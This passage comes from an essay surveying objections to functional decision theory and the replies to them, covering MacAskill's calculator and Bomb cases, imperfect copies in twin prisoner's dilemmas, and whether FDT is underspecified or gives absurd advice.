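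### Where the advice changes

FDT needs some boundary between a statistical sign and a prediction, and MacAskill argues that any boundary would be arbitrary. Suppose a physical process, S, both inclines people to one-box and causes money to be in the opaque box. Since nobody is predicting anything, FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that S affects the box only because another agent examines S and puts the money in if she sees that it will make someone one-box. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one-boxing, because someone is now making a prediction. He then asks what FDT should recommend if this agent only partly understands what she is doing, or doesn't understand it at all.

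Vaniver replies that in the simplest graph, S is upstream of the decision no matter who examines S. Setting the output of the agent's function leaves S unchanged, so FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. This is a good answer to MacAskill's first example, because equation (4) does not treat agents specially.

MacAskill's second example is harder to answer. He imagines S gradually becoming more complicated until it resembles a predictor modelling the agent. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

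Demski and Vaniver both answer that good advice often changes suddenly. If the price of one hotel falls slowly, a traveller should at some point switch to it from another. Near that point, the hotels are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which one she picks. But if a process must either compute the agent's function or not, the advantage of one-boxing in MacAskill's series jumps straight from −$1,000 to $979,000.

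The jump disappears if dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it does when the predictor's model is imperfect. Suppose a predictor runs a perfect simulation with probability k and otherwise predicts from the agent's nationality. The advantage of one-boxing is then $1,000,000k − $1,000, which rises smoothly with k and is positive once k exceeds 0.1%. But a half-finished simulation isn't a random choice between a complete simulation and none, and nobody has explained how to assign it a value of k.

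*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts sudden changes and adds another. An agent should two-box if the predictor uses nationality, and usually if the predictor is a shrewd person relying on instinct, but she should one-box if the predictor can simulate her. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she should one-box inside it and two-box outside it. FDT can easily accommodate this last change, because being simulated and being real are then different observations, and only her output for the simulated case affects the prediction.

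### Imperfect copies

Recent discussion has focused on systems that are similar but not identical. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing his algorithm would change his brother's, or whether changing the algorithm of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 would change that of Claude Opus 4.7. He thinks there is no fact of the matter. He says that FDT gives no recommendation even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. FDT could instead use the probability that the brother cooperates given that the agent does, but he argues that this would turn it into updateless EDT and make it recommend one-boxing when the predictor bases its prediction on a gene.

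A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post shows how an agent could use proof instead of correlation. The agent is a program in a red room, playing a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. The agent's code is in the language C. The twin's is in "c", which is the same language with upper- and lower-case letters swapped. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that FDT cooperates in my situation, and consider the record of the computation that leads it to do so.
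2. If "red" and "blue" trade places throughout this record, the result is still a valid computation. So FDT also cooperates in the blue room when its twin is in the red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So my twin cooperates too.
4. By the same reasoning, if I defect, my twin defects. I should therefore cooperate.

The second step works only if the program treats the two colours symmetrically. If it ever sorts words alphabetically, for example, the altered record may not be a valid computation. A brother's reasoning will differ from the agent's in many more ways, so such a proof is unlikely to exist for him.

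*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes using probabilities instead. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for isomorphisms between her own decision process and other parts of the world, and estimates how likely each one is to be real. She departs from CDT only if acting on one of them raises her expected utility. Her evidence for an isomorphism can include shared code, similar behaviour, and tests in which she tries to make the two processes give different answers.

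An agent can use this procedure to decide whether to cooperate with her brother in Yudkowsky and Soares's twin prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. Let p be the probability that his choice matches hers because of an isomorphism. If it does, cooperating gains her $999,000. Otherwise his choice is independent of hers, and defecting gains her $1,000. Her expected gain from cooperating is therefore $999,000p − $1,000(1 − p), so she cooperates if p is above 0.1%. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, she cooperates only if p is above one half.

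The proposal is offered as one of several "defined variants" that someone could build to do what FDT attempted. Under it, agents who differ in their ability to find isomorphisms will legitimately make different choices. It therefore gives definite advice about imperfect copies only once someone has specified what the agent can find out.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that copies create a paradox. Suppose he plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to him until the game began, and the other player defects. He should then defect too, he says, but this makes their algorithms the same, so he should cooperate, which makes them different again. The argument assumes that a single choice can determine whether two algorithms are the same. If the two players compute the same function, FDT doesn't treat the other player's defection as fixed when it evaluates cooperation.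 If they don't, he should defect, and their making the same choice doesn't make their functions the same.

### Dependence in the agent's own model

Demski has another reply that doesn't require any objective fact about computation. Bayesians already allow the probabilities in a decision problem to be subjective, and one can treat logical counterfactuals the same way, as part of how an agent represents her situation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* fits this reading, since it describes instances of a function as varying together "in the hypothetical scenarios imagined by an fdt agent". On this view, even if MacAskill is right about computation, the agent still has a graph to put into equation (4).

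But on this view, the theory gives an agent definite advice only once her graph is fixed. Two agents with the same evidence might each face a predictor that uses a simulation. The first draws an arrow from her function to the prediction and takes one box. The second interprets the simulation as running some other algorithm, leaves out the arrow, and takes both boxes. Both have followed the equation correctly, so if graphs are purely subjective, the second agent has made no mistake, although she will probably leave with only $1,000.

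A defender of FDT will want to say that the second agent's graph is wrong, and must explain why. It isn't enough that one-boxers tend to get richer, because they also get richer when the predictor looks for a gene, and in that case FDT advises against drawing the arrow. A better test is to vary people's reasoning while keeping their genes the same, as one could with eye colour. If the predictions change too, the second agent has left out something real, and we can establish this without deciding what counts as the same algorithm. But the test doesn't show how strongly a half-finished simulation depends on the agent's function.

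Demski admits that subjectivity has the drawback of giving agents more ways to go wrong. He says that the many ways they can already go wrong when they choose their probabilities are no reason to be happy about adding more.

CDT's advice also depends on the model used, and its defenders also rely on an outside account of supposition. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that some supposed problems for CDT are instead problems for theories of subjunctive supposition. A functional decision theorist could similarly attribute some of FDT's supposed problems to theories of logical supposition. One LessWrong commenter says that Pearl's definitions of causation are ultimately fairly circular, so the foundations of CDT's graphs are unclear too.

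CDT does have one advantage here, since reinterpreting symbols doesn't change what causes what. Pressing keys on one calculator doesn't affect what the other displays, whatever a minus sign means in another country, so MacAskill's example raises no difficulty for CDT.

Demski argued that CDT couldn't escape the problem because "physics is math", so physical counterfactuals are ultimately mathematical ones. A commenter replied that you can write equations for how a physical system's state changes over time, then ask what would happen if the state were suddenly different. This question is well defined even if the change breaks the laws of physics. Demski agreed that his argument was inadequate and withdrew it. So although both theories need a model, CDT has a clearer account of what would make its model correct.

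### Bomb

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice can be terrible. In his case "Bomb", an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent, put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and left Left empty if the simulation chose Left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying that it had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

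MacAskill says FDT recommends taking Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right. He thinks FDT's recommendation violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option would bring should take the best one.

The advice depends on what the simulation saw. One commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say whether it saw a bomb in Left. Let D be the amount in dollars that the agent would give to avoid burning to death. There are at least three possibilities, where b in the last row is the fixed probability that the bomb is there:

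| What the prediction depends on | Average cost of "Left" on seeing a bomb | Average cost of "Right" on seeing a bomb | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she would do if she saw a bomb | D × 10⁻²⁴ | about $100 | Left, if D is below $10²⁶ |
| What she would do if she saw no bomb | D × 10⁻²⁴ | $100 × 10⁻²⁴ | Right |
| Her nationality | D × b | $100 × b | Right |

(The second row assumes that she takes Left when she sees no bomb, because Left is free.) FDT recommends taking the bomb only in the first row. Even there, it recommends paying the $100 if burning to death is bad enough, just as it recommends paying a blackmailer who makes enough mistakes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor considered what the agent would do in "exactly this situation".

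In that version, defenders of FDT mostly accept that the agent should take Left. Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He thinks we should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns the outcome. Vaniver compares MacAskill's criticism to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

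Vaniver also describes a less extreme bet. A good predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $1 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $2, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average, and one who wouldn't gains nothing. But an agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs will keep her dollar when the coin lands tails, so she can't profit from the bet unless she can bind herself in advance to pay.

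The commenter who noticed the ambiguity thinks a version of MacAskill's objection does work against UDT as a theory for humans. If the simulation also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. A purely selfish agent would reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, and that Left will kill her if she is real, so she should take Right. UDT can't produce this recommendation, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter presumes the same is true of FDT.

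### Absurd advice and no advice

Critics often object both that FDT is underspecified and that its recommendations are wrong. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* lists FDT's counterintuitive results and its lack of a theory of counterpossibles as separate challenges. Bentham's Bulldog says both that FDT gives no real recommendations and that the recommendations it "supposedly gives" are extremely implausible. Taken literally, the last two claims can't both be true of the same case, because if FDT recommends nothing in Bomb, it doesn't recommend burning to death there.

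A critic can consistently say that FDT gives absurd advice in some cases and no advice in others. The first charge requires a case like the first row of the table, where someone has stipulated that the prediction depends on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. The second applies where nobody has stipulated a dependence, as with a brother or a half-finished simulation.

But MacAskill's argument about calculators isn't limited to the second kind. He says that even when a predictor simulates the agent, there is no fact about whether the simulation runs her algorithm. If so, there is also no fact about whether FDT recommends Left in Bomb. Bentham's Bulldog faces a similar difficulty. In a footnote, he exempts algorithms with perfectly correlated outputs from his complaint about similarity, but the predictor in Bomb sometimes makes mistakes, so the exemption doesn't cover that case.

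Both critics can avoid the inconsistency by presenting the complaints as a dilemma. If the simulation counts as computing the agent's function, FDT gives absurd advice in Bomb. If nothing settles whether it counts, FDT gives no advice in either Bomb or Newcomb's problem. A defender then can't stipulate that the simulation counts to get the million in Newcomb's problem and reject that stipulation in Bomb.

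Demski responds to the complaint that FDT leaves questions open by saying that it was vague "partly by design", because he understands it as an umbrella term for the decision theories developed at MIRI. If so, FDT has no single verdict where its versions disagree, as they do in Bomb. MacAskill claims that FDT "in any form" violates Guaranteed Payoffs. This is true of equation (4) and of the policy-selecting version, but not of updateful FDT, which Demski identifies with TDT. An updateful agent who sees the bomb takes its presence as given and pays $100 for Right, just as she takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.
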